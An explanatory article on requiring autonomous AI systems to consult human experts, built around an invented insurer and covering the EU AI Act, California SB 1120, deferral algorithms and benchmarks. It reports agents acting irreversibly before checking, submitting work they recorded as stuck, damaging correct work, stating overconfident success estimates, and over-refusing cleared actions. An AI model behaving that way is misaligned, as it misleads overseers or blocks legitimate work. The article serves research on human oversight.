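# Requiring autonomous AI systems to consult human experts before they decide

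## What a required expert consultation is

A required expert consultation is a step at which an autonomous AI system must wait for human experts to give a judgment before it continues. For example, an AI system that handles health insurance requests may settle most of them alone but need a doctor to look at the file before it can refuse a cancer treatment. The point at which the system must wait is called a consultation point.

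Required expert consultation is a form of what researchers and lawmakers call human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, rather than by whether a person is present. They also warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so. Required consultation is narrower than most oversight because the people consulted are experts in the matter at hand and give their judgment before the system acts. Its design draws on research into how to question experts and combine their answers, and on decades of work on how people supervise automated machinery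 in aviation and nuclear power.

### An invented insurer

The calculations in this and later sections use figures from an invented case. An insurer's AI decides 10,000 treatment requests a month. Each request has a right answer, approve or refuse, and a wrong decision costs 20,000 euros. Having one expert review one request costs 100 euros, and a single expert is right on 80% of the cases sent for review.

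At these prices, a review pays for itself if it prevents, on balance, one wrong decision in every 200 cases reviewed. Sending every case to an expert would cost a million euros a month, as much as fifty wrong decisions. An expert who errs on one case in five would also overturn some decisions that the AI had right.

The figures are hypothetical, and weighting all errors equally is a simplification, because a wrongful refusal harms a patient while a wrongful approval costs the insurer money. Insurers do use AI for prior authorization, the decision before treatment on whether to cover the care. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an overview by a US health policy organisation, cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 states. Of the insurers that responded, 84% used AI or machine learning for tasks that include prior authorization.

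### The parts of a consultation point

A consultation point has six parts, which come into play in this order:

1. The stopping rule determines which cases wait. A fixed gate sends every decision of a named kind to experts, whatever the system's confidence: every refusal of surgery, say. A trigger sends an individual case because of a score, such as an estimated 30% chance that the AI is wrong.
2. The panel is the group of experts who judge one case. It may be a single physician.
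3. The question is what the experts have to answer, together with the material they get to see. "Is this operation medically necessary?" and "Do you object to this refusal?" may draw different answers from the same doctor about the same file.
4. The combining rule turns several answers into one result, for example by majority, by unanimity or by averaging probabilities.
5. The effect on the AI's action is what the system must do for each possible result, including the case where nobody answers.
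6. The record shows who judged, what they saw, what they answered and what the system then did. Without it nobody can work out later whether the experts were right.

Software designers already build a shorter version. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which covers applications that run on AI agents, describes a review episode that pauses the action, shows the context to a reviewer, records the decision and resumes according to the reviewer's input. Some episodes start at fixed gates, which are checkpoints that the designers wrote into the specification. Others start from triggers, such as unusual behaviour or mounting cost, which the software that coordinates the agents detects. The sequence needs a combining rule only if there is more than one reviewer, because reviewers can disagree.

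### Binding consultation, advice and monitoring

Suppose the insurer's AI is about to refuse a request and the panel says the treatment is necessary. Under binding consultation, the AI must approve it. Under advisory consultation, the AI must wait for the panel's answer but may still refuse. Under monitoring after the fact, the refusal has already gone out, and experts who find it wrong can only repair the damage or change how the system treats later requests.

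*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a causal test for part of this. The human is a "gate" if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and a "switch" if the process reaches a decision by default and they can only interrupt or alter it. Baum and Laux apply the test to an older scale of automation levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux see the step from level 5 to level 6 as a change in kind, although on the scale it is one more increment.

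A consultation point can be a gate or a switch, depending on what happens when the experts don't respond. If they have 48 hours to review a refusal, for example, a gate keeps the request pending after the deadline, while a switch lets the refusal go out automatically. With a switch, a busy week in the medical department is enough to let through refusals that no doctor has seen. The designer can turn one arrangement into the other by changing the default for when time runs out.

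The causal test does not separate binding consultation from advice, though. A system that must wait for an opinion it is free to ignore still cannot decide without the experts, so it passes as a gate. Yet if it follows its own answer whenever they disagree, the consultation changes none of its decisions, and the insurer has paid 100 euros a case for nothing. Advice is worth its price only if some rule limits when the system may depart from it. A binding rule has to be one that neither the system nor hurried staff can bypass. *Recital 73* of the European Union's AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, similarly states that high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override.

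Monitoring after the fact is cheaper and easier to scale. In the setting of *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read the logs of students' chats with an AI and give structured feedback on its answers. The students have already read those answers, so the feedback can improve only later ones. Baum and Laux point out that the amount of time that passes is not what matters here. If an organisation holds its decisions until a batch review is over, the reviewers can still stop any of them.

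Monitoring can also reveal problems that a panel reviewing a single case cannot, such as whether the system refuses one group of patients more often than another. Detecting this takes data from many decisions, and Gaube and colleagues assign the task to a separate, slower layer of oversight. Most real systems will need a mixture of oversight methods. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The insurer could likewise require expert consultation before each refusal and check a sample of approvals each month.

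### Calibration, independence and deferral

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. For example, an expert might rate 50 requests as 90% likely to be medically necessary. If 45 of them prove necessary, the expert is calibrated at that level. If only 35 do, the expert is overconfident, since only 70% were necessary. An insurer that trusted the ratings and approved all 50 would expect five wrong approvals, costing 100,000 euros in total, but would get fifteen, costing 300,000.

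An expert can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the individual case. If 70% of all requests are necessary, someone who writes "70%" on every file without opening it is perfectly calibrated but no help, so a calibration score cannot be the only test of an expert. The AI's own probabilities need calibration too. A trigger for consultation set at a 30% chance of error works as intended only if the system is wrong in about 30 of every 100 cases to which it assigns that probability.

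Two experts' judgments are independent if an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. Suppose each expert is wrong on 20 of 100 cases. If they err independently, both are wrong on about 4 of the 100. If the second expert errs on half the cases the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 10. If they always err together, both are wrong on 20, and the second review catches none of the first expert's errors.

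Keeping the experts apart does not guarantee independence. Two doctors who never speak to each other but read only the AI's summary of a file will tend to make the same mistake when the summary omits a test result. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgment alongside a machine from people who form it through the machine. In their examples, a radiologist who reads the mammogram and the patient's history as well as the AI's flags judges alongside the machine, while a surgeon who sees organs beneath the tissue through an augmented-reality display judges through it. Both may have the same formal power over the outcome, but their value as a check on the machine can differ greatly.

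Deferral means handing a case to a human instead of acting on the AI's own answer. Gaube and colleagues use the word "handover" for something similar, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. To do so safely, they must know enough about the situation. If the insurer's AI has a 40% chance of being wrong about a request, acting on its answer carries an expected loss of 0.4 × 20,000 = 8,000 euros. Deferring to one expert costs the 100-euro fee plus an expected loss of 0.2 × 20,000, or 4,100 euros in total, so the case should go to the expert. If the AI's chance of error is 5%, acting has an expected cost of 1,000 euros and deferring still costs 4,100, so consulting the expert would be worse, assuming the expert is no more than 80% accurate on this case too.

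### The two-person rule in the EU's AI Act

Legislators have already specified some of the six parts for a few kinds of decision. Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, and most of it concerns ways to override or stop them. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it with a stop button or something similar.

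Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance from features such as the face. An organisation that uses such a system may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the requirement does not apply where Union or national law considers it disproportionate. *Recital 73*, in the preamble, softens the rule further. The two people may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the person operating the system, and automatic entries in the system's log can suffice as the record. The word "separately" therefore does little to guarantee independence, because one of the two confirmations may come from an operator who has worked with the system's matches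 all day.

The rule will not apply until 2 December 2027. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that will assess compliance. A system already on the market before the new date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

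Article 14 requires the two people to be competent but specifies no way to measure their competence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes regulators' choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take far more resources. Article 14 also doesn't specify what the two people see, such as whether the second knows the first one's verdict.

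The stranger gap is in how the paragraph handles disagreement. If one of two people refuses to confirm, the organisation may not act, but "at least two" doesn't limit how many people it may ask. Suppose each person wrongly confirms a false match 20% of the time, independently of the others. A false match then gets at least two confirmations in 4% of cases with two people, about 10% with three and about 26% with five. An organisation that kept asking until two people confirmed would comply with the paragraph's wording but lose most of the protection.

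### Denials of care in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, governs utilization review, the process in which a health insurer checks whether care is medically necessary. Under the law, an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. State regulators audit the software and can impose penalties, according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

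The legislature's digest of the bill describes review by physicians and other competent professionals as existing law; the new clause keeps software from taking their place. The ban lists denial, delay and modification, but not approval. A further sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to a professional. This could sound broader, but the sentence refers back to a subdivision about denying and modifying requests. On that reading, an insurer may let its AI approve requests alone. At the hypothetical insurer's prices, reviews would then cost 100,000 euros per thousand refusals.

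SB 1120 is more specific than the AI Act about deadlines and records. The insurer normally has five business days to decide once it has the information it needs, and at most 72 hours when the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. If it will miss the deadline because it needs to consult an expert reviewer, it must tell the patient and the treating provider in writing, specify the reviewer and give an expected date. A written refusal to the provider must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for it. These rules matter particularly for triggers, because an AI that holds a request in a queue for experts comes close to delaying care itself. The notice and deadline rules limit how long the request can wait.

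The professional must review the provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. The insurer decides whether the professional also sees the AI's proposed answer, and whether it appears before or after the professional has formed a view. The insurer also decides how much time to allow for each file, which affects the risk that reviewers approve without reading. The insurer must periodically review the accuracy of its software, but the statute sets no comparable test for the professionals beyond licence and competence. Only one professional is required, so there need not be a panel whose members could disagree. If the professional and the AI disagree, the professional's decision stands. A patient who disagrees with the professional can file a grievance.

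Other states have followed. *AI health insurance laws* (2026), from the trade organisation RISE Health, counts seven that passed laws on AI in coverage decisions that year. Utah's law addresses independence most directly, requiring insurers from January 2027 to base adverse decisions on a reviewer's independent medical judgment. But all these laws have limited reach. Most American workers with employer insurance belong to plans that the employer funds itself, and KFF notes that federal law generally exempts such plans from state insurance rules.

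## When the system must stop and ask

California's ban on denials of care by software is a fixed gate because it applies however confident the insurer's AI is. Where the law sets no rule, the designer chooses which cases wait for experts, using gates, triggers based on a score, or both. A gate is easy to enforce, but it also stops many cases the AI would have decided correctly. A trigger stops fewer of those cases if its score accurately identifies the doubtful ones.

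### Decisions that belong behind a fixed gate

The clearest case for consulting an expert is an irreversible decision. If the insurer wrongly refuses physiotherapy, an appeal can correct this a few weeks later, but an appeal cannot help a patient whose tumour has become inoperable in the meantime. The system should also ask before very expensive decisions, because a mistake over a therapy priced at two million euros costs as much as 4,000 reviews by a panel of five. It must ask when the law reserves a decision for people, as California's does for some decisions. Finally, it should ask about cases unlike those it was tested on, such as a newly licensed drug or a group of patients missing from the test data.

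*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building AI agents, combines gates and a trigger in one rule. The agent must consult a human if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one condition is enough, so high confidence does not override the list or the spending limit. But an irreversible action missing from the list still goes ahead if the agent is confident and the cost is within the limit.

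The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) blocks actions that match a "deny" rule, lets through those that match an "allow" rule, and sends all others to a human. Designers write these rules according to whether an action can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. Sending unmatched actions to a human suits untested cases better than asking only in listed cases, because designers can't list cases they didn't foresee.

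The insurer could stop requiring the AI to consult an expert about a new drug after testing it on enough cases. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone* proposes requirements that stay in place however capable the system becomes. They apply at "non-delegable junctures", which are stages of expert work where people have to set the standards of quality. Its examples come from qualitative content analysis, a method of coding texts by theme, and include refining the codebook.

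A confidence score cannot replace the requirement to stop and ask. Checking a score requires cases with known outcomes, and there are none outside the range in which the system was tested, so no evidence supports a 95% score for an unfamiliar drug. If the law reserves a decision for a human, the system must ask whatever its score.

When an action is irreversible, the warning often comes too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. Each pair consisted of a task the agent should carry out and a near-copy with one change that made acting wrong, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records. A model had to handle both tasks correctly to get credit for a pair, so always acting or always refusing would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%.

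Some agents noticed the problem only after they had acted. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, they cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat and then reported that the rebooking had failed. Requiring human approval for cancellations would have stopped them in time.

A gate can also limit the damage when the agent's beliefs are wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. A score from such an agent would reflect its mistaken belief. One safeguard instead held back destructive commands until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. It cut harmful over-correction by about 72%, though it left more false confessions in place.

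This protection works only if the AI does not decide whether the gate applies. A gate on "every refusal of surgery" is weak if the AI labels which requests are for surgery. The insurer could instead put the check in the software that sends refusal letters, so that no letter goes out without a record of the panel's judgment. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes hooks, which let operators attach such checks to events like a tool call or a file write. Spending limits need similar care, because a limit on each payment does not stop ten payments just below it.

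### The formula for a trigger

For decisions outside the gates, the question is whether a review is worth its price. Let *p* be the AI's chance of error on a case, *q* the panel's chance of error, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the cost of a mistake. If the AI acts alone, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. If it consults the panel and follows the answer, the expected cost is *c* + *q* × *L*. Consulting is cheaper when

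*p* × *L* > *c* + *q* × *L*,

which, after dividing by *L*, becomes

*p* > *q* + *c* / *L*.

In the invented case, a panel of five independent experts costs 500 euros, and its majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. The threshold is therefore 5.8% + 500/20,000 = 8.3%. At that chance of error, acting and consulting both cost 1,660 euros. If the AI has a 15% chance of error, acting costs 3,000 euros and the panel is the better choice. The threshold for a single expert is 20% + 100/20,000 = 20.5%, so the same case would not be worth sending to one expert.

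In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives the same rule for an AI agent that can hand its work to a stronger, more expensive model. The agent hands over when its chance of being right falls below the expert's accuracy minus *c*/*L*, which for the insurer's panel is 94.2% − 2.5% = 91.7%. Shaikh also adds the cost of the computation still needed to finish, so an agent with most of its work ahead should hand over sooner.

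*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses a simpler threshold that assumes the human is always right. This removes *q* and lowers the insurer's threshold to 2.5%. Because real experts make mistakes, that threshold would send too many cases to the panel. A case with a 5% chance of error, for example, would go to the panel at an expected cost of 1,660 euros, when letting the AI act alone would cost 1,000.

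The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a mistake cost only 2,000 euros, the AI should act alone up to a 30.8% chance of error. If it cost 200,000 euros, the threshold would be about 6%. Under this formula, the threshold never falls below the panel's own error rate of 5.8%, however large the stakes, so an AI that puts its chance of error at 3% never has to ask.

### What the formula assumes

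The formula uses the AI's stated chance of error as if it were correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If the insurer's AI understates its chance of error by ten points, it acts alone on cases where the true chance is as high as 18.3%. At 18.3%, acting alone costs 3,660 euros on average, while a panel would cost 1,660. Shaikh proves an upper bound on the excess cost, which depends on how badly calibrated the estimate is, and concludes that improving calibration matters more than refining the decision rule.

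The formula also uses the same panel error rate for every case. But the cases a trigger selects are harder than average for the AI and may be harder for experts too, for instance because a test result is missing from the file. If the panel errs on 15% of them, the threshold for those cases should be 17.5%.

Finally, the simple formula assigns the same cost to every mistake. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 refusals, of which 30 are wrong. Under the formula, this 3% error rate is too low to justify consulting. A panel that reviewed all 1,000 would catch about 28 of the wrongful refusals, but it would also turn about 56 correct refusals into wrongful approvals and cost 500,000 euros. If a wrongful approval costs 20,000 euros, the review pays for itself once a wrongful refusal does more than about 57,500 euros of harm. Since a wrongful refusal can damage a patient's health or be fatal, requiring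 review of refusals can be right even when the formula rules it out.

### Learning to defer

A designer can use learning to defer, which trains the system to recognise where the experts do better than the AI, instead of assuming one error rate for the experts. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form, in which training produces a predictor, which answers, and a selector, which chooses between that answer and the expert's. The training loss is 1 if the selector keeps the predictor's answer and it is wrong. If the selector defers, the loss is a fixed penalty for asking, plus 1 if the expert is wrong.

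When the price of asking is set at *c*/*L*, or 0.025 for the insurer, the trigger formula again gives the lowest expected loss, but *p* and *q* now vary from case to case. Suppose the AI errs on 12% of heart surgery requests and 12% of requests concerning a rare metabolic disease, while the panel errs on 3% and 15% respectively. A learned rule would defer the heart cases to the panel and leave the others to the AI. Pugnana and colleagues note that most of the literature sets the price of asking to zero, so an organisation that copies a published method has to add its own costs.

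The loss jumps between fixed values, so it is hard to minimise directly. Much of the research therefore concerns smoother substitutes that lead to the same rule. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) traces the approach to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, whose loss was not guaranteed to lead to that rule. It credits Mozannar and Sontag with a 2020 substitute that had this guarantee.

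The practical obstacle is the amount of data required. In experiments by Bary and colleagues, the learning methods needed 8,000 labelled examples from every expert for one dataset and 50,000 for another. When an expert joins or leaves, the organisation may have to retrain the system.

Deferral also wastes information when the AI and the expert each have facts the other lacks. Pugnana and colleagues describe a case with four possible diagnoses where the AI has only the vital signs and the doctor has only the patient's history. Either one narrows the diagnosis to two candidates, so the AI and the doctor are each right half the time. A selector that chooses between them using only the vital signs cannot raise the accuracy above one half, but a model given both the vital signs and the history is always right.

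Their alternative, learning to ask, feeds the expert's contribution into a second model that makes the decision. It can also work within a budget. If the insurer can afford expert input on 500 requests a month, the optimal rule is to ask about the 500 where that input would reduce the expected loss most. But the law may rule out this approach. In California, an AI could not refuse care if it merely took the professional's view into account.

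### Deferral by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the AI's answer into a set of plausible answers, without a trained selector, and sends the case to an expert if the set contains more than one. The designer chooses a tolerated miss rate, say 5%. The method then uses the AI's scores on a batch of cases with known answers to measure how atypical each true answer was, and sets a cutoff that 95% of the true answers meet. For a new case, the set contains every answer that meets the cutoff. It includes the true answer at least 95% of the time, provided the new cases come from the same mix as the batch. A new drug or a change in who applies can change that mix.

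Bary and colleagues also use the set to choose the expert. Suppose an AI that classifies skin lesions has narrowed a photograph down to melanoma or a harmless mole. The method looks up how often each expert was right on past cases where the true answer and the expert's answer were both among those two. It sends the photograph to the expert who did best, even if that person is weak on other lesions.

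Researchers tested the method on everyday images and on skin lesions, using simulated experts for the lesions. For the lesions, it needed 840 labels per expert, including the cases used for tuning, while the learning methods used 8,000. Its accuracy was competitive on the everyday images. On the lesions, it was more accurate than all the learning methods when used with two of the three AI models. To add an expert, an organisation only needs to supply that person's record.

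The guarantee covers the miss rate across all cases together, not the rate among cases that the AI decides alone. Suppose the insurer's AI chooses between "approve" and "refuse" with a 5% miss rate. On 5,000 of the 10,000 requests, both answers remain in the set, so it must contain the right one. All of the misses, up to 500, therefore fall among the other 5,000 requests, which the AI decides by itself. Its error rate there can reach 10%, which is twice the overall rate and above the 8.3% at which a panel is worthwhile.

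### When experts are busy and most outcomes stay hidden

Reviews also take time, and each case sent to the experts delays those behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this delay in an algorithm called KL-PBD. The reliability of the AI's confidence is unknown at the start, and the algorithm learns it from the experts' verdicts. Those verdicts arrive only after a case has passed through the queue, and cases the AI decides alone never get one, so nobody finds out whether it was right.

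The algorithm needs a confidence level for each answer. In the experiments, a language model answered every question 20 times, and the level was the number of answers that agreed. KL-PBD then works as follows:

1. It begins by treating the AI as wrong every time, at every confidence level.
2. When a case arrives, it takes in any new verdicts and updates the share of reviewed cases that the AI had right at each level.
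3. It replaces that share with a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the verdicts so far. If *n* reviews gave a share *h*, this is the smallest *a* for which *n* × kl(*h*, *a*) ≤ log *T* + log log *T*. Here *T* is the total number of rounds, and kl (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two probabilities are.
4. It calculates what one more deferral would cost now, namely the expert's fee plus the expected later cost of a longer queue. It finds the later cost by working backwards from the last round.
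5. It divides that total by the cost of a wrong answer and subtracts the result from 1. This gives the accuracy the AI needs in order to act alone.
6. It defers the case if the pessimistic estimate is below that threshold, and otherwise accepts the AI's answer.

With 100,000 rounds, 20 correct answers out of 20 reviews give a pessimistic estimate of only about 50%, and reaching 93% takes 200 out of 200. In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 unit for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting, so the threshold could never exceed about 69%. As the queue grows, the threshold falls and the AI must handle more doubtful cases itself. In other simulations, raising the penalty for waiting a hundredfold cut the share of deferred cases from 50% to 23% and the accuracy of final answers from 91% to 81%.

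Pessimism about the AI's accuracy keeps the algorithm from ending expert review too early. Suppose the AI is right 60% of the time at some level, but the first few reviewed cases are all correct. A rule that relies on the plain average then accepts every later case at that level, so it receives no more verdicts and never corrects the average. Saketos and colleagues ran such a rule 100 times on each test. On one set of mathematics questions, its excess loss over the best possible policy ranged from 11 units to 10,658, depending largely on early luck.

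KL-PBD's advantage was largest where the model's confidence score was least reliable. On medical exam questions, the model Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time at its highest confidence level. Over 100,000 questions, KL-PBD's excess cost was about 100 units, compared with about 2,200 for the rule based on averages and 2,600 for one that took the confidence score at face value. An algorithm that learned from verdicts but ignored the queue had an excess cost of about 7,600. On some mathematics questions, where the score was already well calibrated, taking it at face value led to a lower cost than KL-PBD, which is pessimistic and so requests some reviews that turn out to be unnecessary.

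Two features limit the scheduling rule's use for consultation points. It assumes that experts are always right, so an insurer would have to add the panel's error rate to the cost of deferral. And when the queue is full, the AI's answer goes out without review, which makes the experts a switch rather than a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. A rule of this kind can govern triggers, but not a fixed gate, where cases have to wait until an expert reviews them.

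### Whether language models ask at the right time

An AI agent built on a language model often has no separate trigger for consulting a human, so the model itself decides whether to carry on or ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of hotel bookings, loan applications, comments on Wikipedia and film ratings. Each model had to predict outcomes, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and received a hint about how accurate a simple statistical rule was on cases of that kind. It then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate to a human.

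Comparing hints of different accuracy gave an estimate of each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Two other models had estimates above 100%, meaning they tended to escalate even when the hint's stated accuracy was close to 100%. At the insurer's prices, the right threshold is 91.7%. GPT-5-nano would come close to it by accident, while GPT-5-mini would decide alone with an almost even chance of being wrong. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold.

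The models also misjudged their own accuracy and were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages could hide these errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one Wikipedia comment condition.

Instructions helped some models. When a wrong answer was penalized four times as heavily as an escalation, Qwen3.5-9B made the choice with the lower expected penalty in 62% of cases. Giving it this ratio raised the figure to only 64%, but also letting it reason at length raised it to 79%. Training on worked examples of the calculation raised it to 100%, even on film ratings, which were not in the training data. Without a stated accuracy, however, the trained model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. The calculation is easy to teach, but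 a real agent seldom has a reliable accuracy figure to use in it.

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice that they lack information. Its 300 tasks, in software engineering and in SQL, a language for querying databases, contain 1,131 deliberate gaps where information that the agent needs is missing, vague or contradictory. Most of these gaps come to light only after the agent has started work. One SQL task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated human questions, but it gets answers only to those that target a gap. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

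| Model | SQL, all information given | SQL, agent must ask | Software, all information given | Software, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The failures differed by model. The two GPT models rarely asked and built on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recorded in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway. Trinh and colleagues also score the questions, combining the share of gaps found with the share of questions that were relevant. An agent that finds four gaps out of five by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%. When the researchers trained a smaller model with rewards for relevant questions, its scores rose, and training on SQL tasks also improved its questions on software tasks.

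Newer models do far better. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 80% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 77%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for GPT-5.3 Codex. The figure for Opus 4.6 is higher than the paper's results imply, so the leaderboard and the table are not directly comparable. HiL-Bench also tests only whether models ask when facts are missing, which is easier than knowing to ask when the file is complete but the judgment is doubtful.

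Models can also ask for review too often. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gave language models descriptions of 106 workplace decisions, along with all the evidence, and asked whether each action should proceed or wait for review. Across 30 combinations of model and setting, the models held back 28.1% of the actions that the evidence had cleared and allowed only 1.0% of the unsafe ones. In a scenario modelled on the Apple Card controversy, every combination held back a credit increase even though its fairness checks were complete and signed.

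The rate of wrongful holds depends on who judges the cases. With labels from three independent raters, it rose to 41.1%, and scenarios that resemble famous incidents were barely harder than the others. Even at the lower rate of 28.1%, an insurer would send 2,810 of every 10,000 sound decisions to a panel and pay 1.4 million euros for those reviews.

A difference in test design helps reconcile these results. SteerBench-Work shows the model the risk and asks only for a verdict, while AgentAbstain and HiL-Bench leave the agent to discover the problem while working. Models seem cautious about risks that someone points out but much less reliable at noticing them unprompted. A consultation point that relies on the model to ask for help therefore has the same weakness.

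### Confident errors and random samples

No trigger catches an error the AI makes with high confidence. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured how common such errors are on 100 difficult programming tasks. Three models attempted the tasks, and a second copy of each then reviewed the result and estimated the chance it was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but its success rate was 22%. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Across all the methods they tried, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher.

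Recalibration fixes only part of the problem. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates against known results, so that they matched its success rate almost exactly. But rescaling does not change the order of the cases, and the original estimates ranked a success above a failure only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A trigger based on the rescaled estimates would send nearly everything to experts or nearly nothing.

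Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs helped more. The share of failed tasks that received a confident estimate fell from 72% to 45%. Asking other models for a second opinion was less useful. When all three models estimated their chances before starting, they agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct.

The AI should therefore not be the only judge of when to ask. Some triggers can use facts that can be checked without the model, such as a missing page in the file or a request for review from the patient's doctor. These triggers still miss errors that leave no visible sign, so experts should also review a random sample of unflagged cases.

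Suppose 9,000 of the insurer's requests go through unflagged in a month, and the AI estimates its average chance of error on them at 2%. If the true rate is 6%, the insurer is making 360 more wrong decisions than it thinks, at a cost of 7.2 million euros. Sending 300 of the requests to panels of five costs 150,000 euros. If the panels' errors are independent of the AI's, the panels will disagree with the AI on about 23 cases at a true rate of 2% and about 33 at 6%. Chance alone typically moves these counts by about five, so one month of results gives a fair warning, and two or three months are enough to tell the two rates apart.

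Using a single expert per case would save effort here, but it would not reliably distinguish a true AI error rate of 2% from one of 6%. The experts would disagree with the AI on about 64 cases at 2% and 71 at 6%, a difference that chance could easily hide. The two counts are so close because most of the disagreements would come from the experts' own mistakes.

Even with panels, if the AI's error rate really is 2%, only about 6 of the 23 disagreements are errors by the AI. The insurer should therefore review all 23 files more closely before it changes any decision. The sample is mainly useful for measuring the error rate, which shows whether the trigger's threshold is still based on an accurate figure.

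A random sample can also reveal drops in accuracy that KL-PBD would miss, because KL-PBD assumes that the AI's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. If an update makes the AI less accurate at a level where the algorithm has stopped deferring, only the random sample will still produce verdicts at that level. The insurer can sample more heavily from requests where a mistake would do the most harm, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the overall rate, by counting a case with a one-in-ten chance of selection as ten cases. Software outside the AI's control should select the sample after the AI has settled on its answer, so that the AI can't take special care with the sampled files.

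## How many experts to ask

One doctor costs the insurer 100 euros a case and errs 20% of the time. A panel of five costs 500 euros, and its majority errs 5.8% of the time if the doctors make their mistakes independently. The number of experts worth paying for depends on whether their mistakes are independent and on how much a mistake costs.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. A group votes on two possible answers, one of which is right, and the majority decides. Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the right answer, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) recounts that Condorcet used the model to argue for wider participation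 in decisions.

If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. The same calculation gives 94.2% for five experts and 96.7% for seven.

Panels that decide by majority should have an odd number of members. If a coin toss breaks ties, two experts are no more accurate than one. When each expert is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and they split in 32%. The toss picks the right answer in half of the splits, so the pair is also right 80% of the time. For the same reason, four experts are no more accurate than three. The two confirmations that the AI Act requires work differently, because one refusal blocks the action.

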